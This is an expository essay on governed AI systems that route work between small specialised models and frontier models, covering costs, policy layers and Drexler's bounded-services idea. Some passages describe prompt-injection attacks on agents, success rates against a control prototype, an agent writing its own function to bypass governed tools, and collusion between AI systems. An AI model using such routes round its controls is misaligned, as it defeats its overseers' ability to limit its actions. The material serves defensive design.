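# Using a frontier language model as one governed component while smaller specialised models do most of the work

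## The parts of a governed system and the path of a request

A governed system is software that uses language models under rules the models do not control. The rules determine which model the software may call, what data it may send, and what the model's output may be used for. Some designers want small specialised models and ordinary code to do most of the work in such a system. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose language models available at a given time, is then a replaceable component that the software calls when needed. Other developers put the most capable model in charge of the whole job, and the two groups disagree partly about money and partly about control.

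### What a model is and what a call costs

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training sets. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMBridge* (2024), a paper on cutting the cost of access to models, gives a rule of thumb of roughly 1.3 tokens per word.

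Answering a request takes two phases, which *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) calls prefill and decode. During prefill the model processes all the tokens of the request in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During decode it produces the rest one at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until it produces a special token that ends the answer.

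Longer requests and longer answers therefore take more computing, and providers charge for both by the token. Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time, which leaves much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity idle, whereas it reads input tokens in parallel and uses that capacity well. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that input tokens should be about three times cheaper than output tokens, as long as the text is not so long that other costs dominate. Actual price lists show a wider gap. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both charge five times as much for output as for input on their newest models.

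Customers usually rent a frontier model. Their software sends each request over the internet to the developer's servers, and they pay for the tokens. A small model can run on a machine the customer owns. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Peter Belcak and colleagues from the chip company NVIDIA, defines a small language model as one that fits onto a common consumer electronic device and responds fast enough there to be practical for one user, and a large one as any other language model. Belcak and his colleagues avoided a fixed parameter count because what looks large today may look small in a few years, but as of 2025 they were comfortable calling most models below 10 billion parameters small.

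That definition covers only size. A small model becomes specialised through further training, called fine-tuning, on examples of one narrow task, such as pulling dates and amounts out of letters. "Large" is a much wider class than "frontier", since it includes every mid-range model that doesn't fit on a laptop. A low price doesn't prove that a model is small, because a cheap model running on a developer's servers may still be too large for a consumer device.

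For example, an insurer might receive 10,000 claim letters a day. For each letter, its software sends a model 600 tokens (about 460 words, including the instructions) and gets back 400 tokens. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses the same token counts for an average request, with hypothetical prices chosen to fall within the range that commercial providers charged in September 2026. At those prices, the frontier model costs $0.015 per letter, of which $0.003 is for reading the input and $0.012 is for writing the answer. The small model costs $0.0006 per letter.

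Some real prices are higher than these figures and others are lower. The table adds two models from OpenAI's price list and one from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One letter | 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (illustrative) | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.0006 | $6 |
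| Frontier model (illustrative) | $5 | $30 | $0.015 | $150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00026 | $2.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.0208 | $208 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.026 | $260 |

The large model in the example costs 25 times as much as the small one, and OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6 model costs 100 times as much as its cheapest. These prices change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of an earlier cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by roughly 80%. The new price matched that of the small model in the example, and GPT-6 Luna now costs half that or less.

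The figure of 400 output tokens also leaves out reasoning, which many current models generate before the visible answer and providers bill at the output rate. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) breaks down the cost of running several language models on a benchmark of text tasks. Reasoning accounted for between 28% and 81% of the bill for the models that relied on it heavily. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 8.6 million reasoning tokens and 1.8 million tokens of ordinary output. If the insurer's frontier model reasoned in the same proportion, it would generate some 1,900 reasoning tokens in addition to the 400 visible ones, and a letter would cost about 7 cents instead of 1.5. The 25-fold gap would then hold only if the small model reasoned just as much.

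Even so, using the small model for everything would save $144 a day, or about $53,000 a year, which is modest for a company of this kind. One wrongly paid claim of $5,000 would cancel five weeks of savings. So the price of a call matters less to this insurer than what happens after a wrong answer, which depends on how the system divides control.

### Two ways to divide control

In one design, the insurer gives a frontier model the letter, a goal such as "settle this claim", and a set of tools. Each tool is an ordinary program that can be run at the model's request, for example to look up the customer's policy, send a message or pay money. The model plans the steps, chooses the tools and acts on the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, reserves the word "agent" for systems like this, in which the model directs its own process.

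Claude Fable 5.2 is a current product built for that role. Anthropic describes it as its strongest lead agent and reports that in testing it ran loosely defined engineering work for days, coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents and sometimes more than a thousand. In this design too, the frontier model can assign much of the work to smaller models.

In the other design, a program written in advance fixes the order of the steps and calls a model only for bounded jobs, such as "extract these four facts from this letter". Anthropic calls this a workflow. Belcak and colleagues make much the same distinction between "language model agency" and "code agency". In code agency, a dedicated controller program orchestrates all the interactions, and a language model at most handles the conversation with the user. A governed system adds a policy layer, the ordinary software that holds and enforces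 the insurer's rules on models, data and actions.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes the division by analogy with the layers of a computer, separating a probabilistic execution plane, where models generate text, from a deterministic control plane, where the system handles scheduling and permissions. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same result. A coded rule that blocks payments above $500 without a person's approval will block them however persuasive the letter is, whereas a model instructed to do the same will probably comply but might not. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it explains the design clearly but provides no evidence that the design performs better.

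The right arrangement depends on how well anyone can describe the job beforehand. Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works, and considers workflows more predictable and consistent for well-defined tasks. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps, but warns that their autonomy brings higher costs and errors that may compound. Most claim letters look well defined because they contain a loss, a date and an amount. But some claimants will contradict an earlier letter, or dispute a refusal with three attachments and a surveyor's report, and a fixed sequence of steps written for burst-pipe claims will handle those letters badly.

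A governed system can still pass such a case to a frontier model and let it plan freely within that one job. The system stays governed because every request for more data and every proposed payment must still go through the policy layer. The two designs differ in where the final permission lies, regardless of how much thinking the model does. That difference is what matters to people who approach the subject from safety, such as K. Eric Drexler, who proposed building advanced AI out of bounded services.

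The engineering origin of the code-controlled design is the idea of a compound AI system. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term to a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. Matei Zaharia and colleagues published it in 2024. They had noticed that better AI performance increasingly came from systems of several parts and less often from a single model. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) takes its definition from the same work: a compound system tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. Chen and colleagues put this as a formula,

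Compound AI system = *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*),

where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components, and *D* the design that connects them. For the insurer, *L* contains the small model and the frontier model. *C* contains the customer database, the code that checks dates and the payment software. *D* specifies what calls what, and with whose permission.

The formula covers both designs, because an agent with a frontier model in charge is also a compound system. A second insurer could build such an agent from the same models and database, and only *D* would differ. Zaharia and colleagues' observation was about performance, so it supports building with several parts but does not show which part should be in control.

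The router in a governed system is the component of *D* that picks a model for each request before any model has answered. It is separate from the routing inside many language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains a number of subnetworks, called "experts", and an internal mechanism sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computing per token. Elbakoury and colleagues explain that this mechanism learns its choices together with the rest of the network during training and is never visible to the application calling the model.

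The insurer's router works outside the models and chooses among separate products, each with its own price and way of failing. The insurer can read, change or overrule its decisions. A frontier model with hundreds of experts inside is still, to the insurer, one model with one bill. The router also differs from a load balancer, which spreads web traffic over interchangeable copies of the same server, because sending a letter to the wrong model can produce a wrong answer.

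### One letter, from arrival to effect

Suppose a customer writes that a washing-machine hose burst on 4 March and ruined the kitchen floor, and asks for $1,800.

The letter goes first to the policy layer. Because the letter doesn't mention an injury or a lawyer, the rules allow either model, as long as the software removes the customer's bank details before any model call.

Next the router chooses between the two permitted models. It selects the small one because the letter is short and concerns a common type of damage.

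The small model, which the insurer has fine-tuned on past claim letters, returns a record containing the policy number, the date, the cause and the amount. It also drafts a short acknowledgement to the customer.

That output must pass an acceptance check before the rest of the system uses it. Code confirms that the policy number exists, that the policy was in force on 4 March and that the figure of $1,800 appears in the letter.

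The next step is the effect, which is any change outside the model that follows from its output. The software stores the record in the claim file and sends the acknowledgement. The rules don't allow this step to make payments, so paying the $1,800 requires a separate decision.

Many letters will leave this path before the end. If the small model returns no date, for example, the check fails and the system escalates the letter, which means passing it to the frontier model or to a person. A cascade is an arrangement that always tries the cheaper model first and calls the more expensive one only after a failure like this. In a cascade, an escalated letter costs slightly more than one sent straight to the frontier model ($0.0156 against $0.015) because the insurer pays for both calls. Simple code can't check some qualities, such as whether the acknowledgement is polite and promises nothing. The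 insurer can check those with a judge model, a language model that assesses another model's output, but it then has to pay for another call and trust another model.

The chosen model may also be blocked or out of service, in which case a fallback sends the request to another model. For example, Anthropic says that most Claude applications automatically send queries that trigger Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, while customers who call the model from their own software have to configure the fallback.

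Whether a fallback helps depends on interchangeability, the degree to which one model can replace another without the system failing its own tests. A substitute might correctly read the date in the customer's letter as 4 March but write it as 03/04. If the insurer's code parses that as 3 April, the claim file will contain the wrong date.

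## Why some designers keep the general model out of the centre

Most of the reasons designers have for keeping the general model out of the centre concern control. Cheaper model calls alone give the insurer little reason to build a governed system.

These designers argue that bounded services, each with a set task and an end point, can together be highly capable; that rules outside a model hold however the model behaves; that a system of bounded parts is itself bounded; and that many specialists spread power more widely than one generalist. Any one of these claims could be wrong and the others still be right. For example, someone who expects specialised models to disappear can still want the insurer's payment limit in ordinary code.

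### High capability from bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of systems that each perform a task for a client, such as translating a document. Researchers who worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had usually pictured a single rational agent pursuing goals in the world. In Drexler's model, no service needs every ability. The collection can still become general because it includes services that design, test and release a new system when none exists for a task. This development happens outside the agent, where people can inspect and direct it, rather than through an agent modifying itself out of sight.

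Engineering design is Drexler's fullest example. One component talks with the client and turns their wishes and sketches into an informal description, and another translates the description into technical specifications. The core program generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and tries again. People then decide what to build. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world at large, yet together they would do work that many people expected to require a superintelligent agent.

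In 2023 Drexler adapted the idea to language models and called it an "open agency". Some models propose different plans, others criticise and compare them, a person chooses one, and separate agents carry it out under a budget and a schedule. Drexler uses the wider term "role architecture" for arrangements that assign models to fixed roles like these. By default, each model works on one short task and keeps no memory of it. People can revise the plan between steps, so the arrangement can tolerate a model that usually does roughly what they want but occasionally makes a serious mistake.

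For a disputed claim, the insurer could have one model call draft three possible settlements and another check them for errors, then have a claims handler pick one and ordinary code release the money. The same frontier model could do both the drafting and the checking, since Drexler said explicitly that dividing the labour doesn't mean dividing the competence. So role architectures support separating proposals from actions, but they give the insurer no reason to prefer small models.

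Choosing among plans written by a model gives a person less influence than it may seem. Choosing one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what the person wants, or about 1.6 bits for three settlements. Even a choice among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, while a plan a few kilobytes long contains tens of thousands. Nearly everything in the chosen plan therefore comes from the model that wrote it, and the choice mainly lets the person reject plans. A handler who writes back "offer a repair instead of cash" influences the outcome far more than one who asks for another dozen drafts.

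The argument for small models came later and rests on the cost of training. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, starts from the rule that training computation *C* grows with the number of parameters *N* times the number of training tokens *D*. The best value of *D* grows in proportion to *N*, so

*C* ∝ *N* × *D* ∝ *N*².

The computation that trains one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many. Drexler acknowledges that this comparison counts only computation, and that specialists also need expert evaluation, carefully chosen data and some way of coordinating them. The extra capacity is also useful only where the models learn different things, and a hundred models that each have to learn English will use a good part of it to learn the same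 things.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gave the best-known reason to doubt this approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method using far more computation eventually overtakes it. In 1997 a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern. The insurer's fixed sequence of steps is also human understanding written into code. If the pattern holds, a general model will eventually handle the letters better without those steps.

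Drexler answers that the bitter lesson concerns how people build and train models, and leaves open how they use them. A simple, general training method can produce a model that fills many specialised roles. This seems right for permissions. The program that beat Kasparov still had to make legal moves, and a limit on payments doesn't stop a model from understanding burst pipes. The answer is less convincing for the steps in the workflow. If one step extracts four facts from each letter and discards the rest, a better model at a later step can't recover what was discarded. The bitter lesson is therefore a good reason to avoid hard-coding the reasoning.

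In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses competition to argue against "tool AI", an idea that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward in 2011. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern replies that customers want to reach their destination and would be happy not to drive. A person who must approve each action also becomes a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If human approval takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

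At two minutes a letter, the insurer would need 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time staff, to check 10,000 letters from a model that costs $150. Each person would approve 240 drafts a day and would probably stop reading them. Gwern cites chess played by teams of people and programs, where by about 2007 the human partner's mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to examine and how long to compute learns more efficiently than one that takes whatever it gets. An agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so the best agent is never worse than the best tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. This condition matters a great deal in insurance, because an agent that learns from experience when not to pay will first pay some claims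 wrongly.

A governed system avoids much of the bottleneck because its policy layer is code. Checking a payment limit takes a fraction of a second, and only exceptions wait for a person. The system can also include agents, which Drexler counted as one kind of service from the beginning. But the competitive pressure remains, because every rule blocks some profitable actions, and a rival without the rule earns that profit until something goes wrong.

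Language models have since complicated both positions. In 2019 Drexler found it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Single language models then proved able to translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler conceded in 2023 that this significantly, though not decisively, undercut the argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. By 2025, *Orchestrating Intelligence* was describing generality as a specialty, with large models interpreting the request and delegating its parts. Claude Fable 5.2, with its hundreds of subordinate agents, fits that description and Gwern's prediction equally well, so it does little to settle which position is right.

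The insurer could test whether bounded services match a general agent by giving the same letters, tools and budget to a system of specialists and to a frontier agent, then comparing the settlements, including those for unusual cases. Because Sutton's argument is about a trend, the insurer would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether the specialists' results worsen relative to the agent's. Existing results for small models, which the next section covers, mostly come from single comparisons.

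### Rules outside the model

Suppose the insurer relies on an instruction telling the model never to approve a payment above $500, and the model fails to follow it once in 10,000 letters. At 10,000 letters a day, the insurer should expect about one breach a day. If the letters are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. A better model would lower the breach rate, but enforcing the limit in the payment software's code would bring it to zero, provided every payment goes through that code.

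*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a principle: "the governor must be separate from the governed". The paper is responding to people who expect future models to police themselves, making outside controls unnecessary. It argues that a model's accuracy and judgement remain matters of probability however good they become, so they can't replace an architectural guarantee, which has to hold whatever any single component does.

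Xu and colleagues use everyday examples to show why a model needs controls outside itself. When an outside service returns an error, the model cannot restore it by reasoning, so the software needs a fixed fallback. A job with a $5 budget needs a separate program that tracks spending and stops the job at the limit. An auditor who asks whether a check ran needs a record from the system, because the model's own statement that it ran is not proof. Xu and colleagues compare a model that polices itself to a lawyer who drafts a contract and then judges the dispute over it. They also accept that every layer of control adds time, computation and complexity, which they call an "abstraction tax".

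That was a perspective paper, but several of the same researchers later built a prototype, Arbiter-K. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and NanoBot, in *From Craft to Kernel*. The prototype treats whatever the model produces as a proposal. It labels each proposed action by how confidential the data is and how trustworthy its origin is, and tracks how untrusted material influences later steps. For example, it blocks a command to read a password file and send it to an outside address, because the command combines confidential data with an untrusted origin.

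Attackers often hide instructions in material that an agent will read. In tests of such attacks, the frameworks' own safeguards stopped fewer than 9% of unsafe operations, while Arbiter-K stopped between 76% and 95%. In NanoBot, it wrongly blocked fewer than 6% of harmless operations. Despite this large improvement, a determined attacker still has a good chance of success. If ten attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% when Arbiter-K stops 95% of unsafe operations and 94% when it stops 76%.

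Those figures seem to conflict with the claim that outside rules hold however the model behaves. The most likely explanation is that a rule can be enforced reliably without covering every case. A rule against sending confidential data to strangers works every time its conditions apply, but something first has to identify the data as confidential, and someone has to have thought of the rule.

The claim is weakest on coverage. The insurer's $500 limit stops a payment, but it doesn't stop an acknowledgement that tells the customer "we will of course cover your floor", which the insurer may then have to honour. A stricter policy would permit only the actions on a list. This would block actions nobody thought of, but the list has to include sending letters, and permitted actions can still have unforeseen consequences.

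Sequences cause a related difficulty. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that ordinary access control considers one action at a time. Reading a customer database may be fine and sending an email may be fine, while sending an email after reading the database may be a leak. They propose an engine outside the agent that evaluates every step in the light of what came before:

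*p* = π(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation),

where π is a fixed policy function and *p* is the probability that the step would break the policy. Prompting doesn't evaluate the path at all, and access control is the special case in which π ignores it. The proposal is conceptual and comes without experiments. It extends the rules to any sequence that someone can describe in advance, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push an agent onto paths nobody anticipated.

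They also note that an agent able to write code could write its own email function and bypass the governed one. One defence is to keep the credentials away from the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a design in which all of an agent's contact with the outside passes through a security kernel, and only the kernel holds the signing keys. If the insurer treated its payment credentials the same way, a model could not pay anyone by writing its own code.

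Part of this claim follows from logic. If every route to an effect passes through a check, and the check is correct code that no model can alter, the check holds whatever the model does. Only evidence can show whether a real system meets those conditions and whether its rules cover the harms that matter. Attack tests like those on Arbiter-K provide evidence on both, as long as they also count the harmless actions blocked. For effects nobody named, the insurer would learn more from its own records of losses that triggered no rule.

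### Whether bounded parts make a bounded system

Discussions of AI safety have often assumed that a group of highly capable rational agents would act as one large agent. Drexler considered the case for this extraordinarily weak. It relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, or score for outcomes. These conditions are easy to meet. A program that acts only once, or never, meets them because it can't be inconsistent. Even if every service maximises something, there is no standard way to add up their utilities, so the collection needn't maximise anything.

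One service can also look for faults in what another proposes. A client who distrusts one service can consult a competing one, which isn't possible with a single agent.

This shows that a set of services need not behave as an agent, but doesn't rule it out. Drexler accepted that services could combine into something agent-like by design or by accident, and that the conditions for avoiding this needed further study. Critics of his later proposal pointed to corporations and ant colonies, whose goals can be very hard to change even though no single member sets them.

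Suppose that every month the insurer retrains the small model on letters that led to no further dispute, and adjusts the router to favour whichever model's letters lead to the fewest disputes. Over a year or two, the letters could drift towards wording that discourages people from pursuing valid claims. No component has that aim, each one passes its own tests, and the falling number of disputes looks like good service. If someone replaces the small model, the monthly retraining pushes the new one in the same direction, and a system that returns to the same outcome after a disturbance behaves rather like an agent, whatever its parts are.

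Individually permitted actions can also combine to produce an outcome the rules were meant to prevent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain information related to the deal. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, but the barrier has failed. The number of possible combinations grows fast, and ten permitted actions already allow a million different six-step sequences. People can also combine models that are safe on their own into a system that does harm, a risk that *Orchestrating Intelligence* acknowledges in modular AI generally.

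Designers have reasonable defences. A workflow with a fixed order cuts the million sequences to a handful. The insurer could require a person to review any retraining on outcomes, and could deny its models memory between letters. Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that designers can disrupt it by giving the systems different knowledge and roles. But most of these limits would also work on a single agent, since a designer can give it a deadline, a budget and no memory. The limits themselves constrain the system, and having more parts helps mainly by giving people more places to test it and intervene.

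The financial firm is a counterexample, so the claim is false as a general rule. Finding out whether it holds for a particular system requires running the whole system for a long time, with its feedback loops connected, and looking for drift. Testing the components separately isn't enough. A sharper test is to block one component and see whether the system reaches the same outcome by another route.

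### Whether many specialists spread power

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach for the AI industry as a whole, called expert orchestration. Independent judge models assess other models on particular qualities, such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. Routers then use those assessments to send each request, or part of a request, to the most suitable of perhaps thousands of models.

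Their economic argument starts from the fact that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Customers tend to stay with one product that does everything, because it is inconvenient to find, pay for and learn to use a separate specialised model for each job. A small developer with the best model for, say, contract law therefore struggles to reach them. A router removes that inconvenience by putting all the models behind one interface. Small developers then need to be best at only one thing, and convenience no longer protects the large companies from losing customers to them.

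Quirke and colleagues support this with theory from several fields. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage implies that even a producer who is best at everything should specialise, because their time is limited. A frontier model can run in many copies at once, so the principle applies to it only to the extent that computing power is scarce. Quirke and colleagues also apply Condorcet's jury theorem to panels of judge models. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. But judges fine-tuned from the same base model tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

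Shared origins are also a problem for the argument about power. Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialists will be derived from foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. They see this as a strength, since specialisation gets more value out of each foundation model. But the company behind a foundation model sets its licence and decides whether there will be a successor, so all the businesses that build specialists from that model depend on the same supplier.

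Six of the ten authors, including the first two, work for Martian, a company that sells routing. Their argument may still be right, but they are recommending a market in which a product like Martian's stands between customers and every model. Whoever runs a widely used router sees the requests, ranks the suppliers and decides which of them gets the work. Quirke and colleagues concede that a few companies might dominate, particularly if orchestration becomes centralised or part of frontier systems. They expect routing companies to publish objective rankings because accurate routing depends on honest evaluation. That incentive would weaken if a routing company also earned commission from some of the developers it ranks. *Orchestrating Intelligence* similarly warns that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities of its own.

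The insurer can avoid this by running its own router, which keeps the choice of model in its own code. Concentration becomes a danger when thousands of companies rent the same router. Building a router costs far less than training a frontier model, so dissatisfied customers should find it easier to leave, though how easily depends on the market for routing and on how interchangeable the models behind the router are.

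This claim is also empirical, and testing it would require market data, such as each developer's share of requests and revenue before and after routers spread, and how often customers change their router. The number of specialist models on offer would be weak evidence by itself, because a thousand of them could still depend on three foundation models and two routing companies.

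## Which work small specialised models can take over

The insurer's small model costs one twenty-fifth as much per letter as its frontier model, but the insurer saves money only on letters the small model can handle. The number it can handle depends mainly on how narrow the task is and how much of the task ordinary code can do.

### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak and his colleagues at NVIDIA, claims that small models are powerful enough for the model calls in agents, suit the work better than large models do, and are necessarily cheaper for the vast majority of calls. Its definition of agents includes workflows run by code. The paper still recommends large models for general reasoning and open conversation, but it recommends calling them sparingly and using small models by default.

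Their main observation is that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do. The developer writes long instructions and surrounding code to confine a general model to one narrow job. The insurer, for example, would be renting a model that can prove theorems to extract four facts from a letter. A small model trained for that job should be good enough.

Proponents of small models cite published comparisons as evidence that these models are already strong enough. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored as well as 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and writing code, while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling, which is producing a correctly formed request to another program. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were frontier models at the time, but their developers have since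 replaced them several times. The comparisons therefore show small models catching up with the large models of a year or two earlier. That may be enough for an insurer handling claim letters, because the letters don't get harder every year.

The argument that small models suit this work is partly about format. The code around a model usually expects output in exactly one format, and a generalist that has learned many will occasionally use the wrong one. Fine-tuning can teach a small model to use only the right one. This argument seems weaker now, because developers can also keep a large model to one format without fine-tuning it. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) explains that the software running a model can restrict it at each step to tokens that keep the output valid.

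Developers can change small models faster than large ones. Belcak and colleagues say that fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours of GPU time, so a company can add or correct a behaviour overnight. If a regulator changed what an acknowledgement must say, the insurer could retrain its small model before the next day's letters arrived.

### Objections from scale

The most common objection is that the larger of two models from the same generation will be better at any language task, however narrow. It is based on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size and its performance. Belcak and his colleagues reply that scaling studies hold the architecture constant and leave out fine-tuning. They add that developers can let a small model reason for longer, and that agents break complex jobs into pieces so simple that a broad understanding of language hardly helps.

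Fine-tuning is the best of these replies, but a developer can often fine-tune a large model too, and the large model may well then perform better again. The insurer would have to decide whether the difference was worth 25 times the price. Longer reasoning reduces the saving. If the small model wrote 1,900 reasoning tokens for each letter, its cost would rise from $0.0006 to about $0.0029, which is still a fifth of the price of a frontier call without reasoning. The reply that the job can be split into simple pieces assumes that someone can split it in advance, and nobody can do that for a disputed refusal with three attachments.

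Belcak and his colleagues are less sure about economies of scale. A company that serves one large model to thousands of customers can keep its machines busy all day, while a specialist model with one owner often sits idle. The owner also has to set up the machines and pay people to maintain them. Belcak and his colleagues accept this as a valid view and consider the question unsettled, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models.

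This could decide the matter for the insurer. Its letters need 4 million output tokens a day, an average of 46 per second, which is far below what a modern graphics processor can produce when handling many requests at once. If the insurer rents one at $1 an hour, it pays $24 a day, compared with $6 for buying the calls from a provider. If an engineer on $150,000 a year also spends one day a week maintaining the model, that adds $30,000 a year. Together, these costs cut the annual saving over the frontier model from $53,000 to about $16,000, so the claim that small models are *necessarily* cheaper is too strong for a company of this size.

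### From logged calls to a specialist

An insurer that has started with a frontier model already has what it needs to train a replacement, because every call leaves behind a request and an answer. Belcak and colleagues set out a six-step conversion, which would go roughly like this for the claim letters:

1. The insurer logs every model call except direct conversation with users, recording the prompt, the output and any tool calls. It encrypts the logs and limits who can read them.
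2. It strips out names, medical details and other sensitive data. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model, so at 10,000 letters a day the insurer needs between one and ten days of logs.
3. Software groups similar prompts together to reveal recurring tasks. One group might consist of extracting facts from letters and another of summarising repair estimates.
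4. For each task, the insurer picks one or more candidate models, looking at their abilities, their licences and the memory they need.
5. It fine-tunes each candidate on the examples for its task. It can also use distillation, which trains the small model to imitate the outputs of the large one.
6. It retrains the small models and the router from time to time on new data.

Fine-tuning on logged answers from the frontier model is already a form of distillation, and the small model will learn the frontier model's mistakes too. Sharma and Mehta recommend collecting only successful interactions, 10,000 to 50,000 of them. The insurer could do this by keeping the letters whose extracted facts a claims handler later confirmed. It would then have fewer examples of difficult letters, because the frontier model tends to get those wrong.

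Fine-tuning is cheap partly because it needn't change every parameter. In low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes a large matrix of the model's parameters, *W*, and trains two thin matrices whose product adjusts it:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *k* rows and *d* columns, then *B* has *k* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. Training therefore sets *r*(*k* + *d*) values instead of *kd*. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and *r* = 16, it sets 65,536 values instead of about 4.2 million, or about 1.6% as many. The resulting add-on, called an adapter, is small enough that the insurer could keep a separate one for each task.

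In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) used a variant of this method on models of up to 3 billion parameters, intended for a modest graphics processor. The models answered multiple-choice questions about small, structured tasks, such as picking out all the email addresses in a passage. On 108 test questions, the best model improved from 71 correct answers to 100, but the smallest, with 135 million parameters, improved only from 28 to 34. Gains also varied by task, and some models became worse at following constraints or at multiple-choice reasoning, because an adapter that improves one skill can weaken another.

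These results are encouraging but probably overstate the models' accuracy. With 108 test questions, the best model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 96%. The full set of 1,085 questions also came from just 158 question stems, and Cersosimo divided it between training and testing by topic. Most test questions therefore probably resembled the training questions more closely than real customers' letters would, since customers don't write from templates. Even at 100 correct out of 108, the insurer would get about 740 letters a day wrong.

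Fine-tuning can save tokens even when it hardly improves the answers. *String* (2026), a paper about an operating system for agents, describes fine-tuning four open models on records of agents' real work and testing them on 20 new tasks. A model with 4 billion parameters completed 14 tasks, up from 12 before fine-tuning. That gain could easily be chance, but the model wrote 65% fewer tokens per task. All four models wrote at least 50% fewer tokens than before, mainly because they had stopped working out the system's commands by trial and error.

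*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with 350 million parameters passed 77.55% of ToolBench, a test of tool use, while ChatGPT passed 26%. The ChatGPT score is an old baseline from a model that wasn't fine-tuned for the test. The comparison supports the idea that training on a narrow task can make up for being much smaller, but it provides little evidence of how the small model would compare with a current frontier model.

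### How much of the work can move

Belcak and his colleagues estimated what share of model calls small specialised models could take over in three open-source agents. They estimated 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with roles such as architect and engineer. They estimated 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots and simulating a user's input. In each case, they thought small models could do the routine, repetitive work, while large ones should keep tasks such as planning, debugging and handling unexpected errors.

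The authors estimated these percentages by looking at what each agent uses its models for and judging which uses seemed simple enough. They didn't replace any calls and measure the results.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) measures this by converting a home-automation system already in use. Small models could take over 28% of the spending on hosted models with no loss in task success. This figure is a share of spending, whereas the 40% to 70% from Belcak and his colleagues is a share of calls, so the two may be compatible. If 60% of an agent's calls can move to small models, and each costs a quarter as much as one of the others, those calls make up only 27% of the bill. A company that moved them would therefore save at most 27%, not 60%.

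The home-automation study tested models separately at each place where the system calls one. The ranking of models changed between places, and the larger model wasn't always better. When the system had to act on the home, the small models' weakness was more calibration than accuracy. They were miscalibrated in both directions, presumably because some were too ready to act and others too reluctant. A small model that extracts facts well might still be bad at recognising when a letter is too unclear to process, so the insurer needs to test each step separately.

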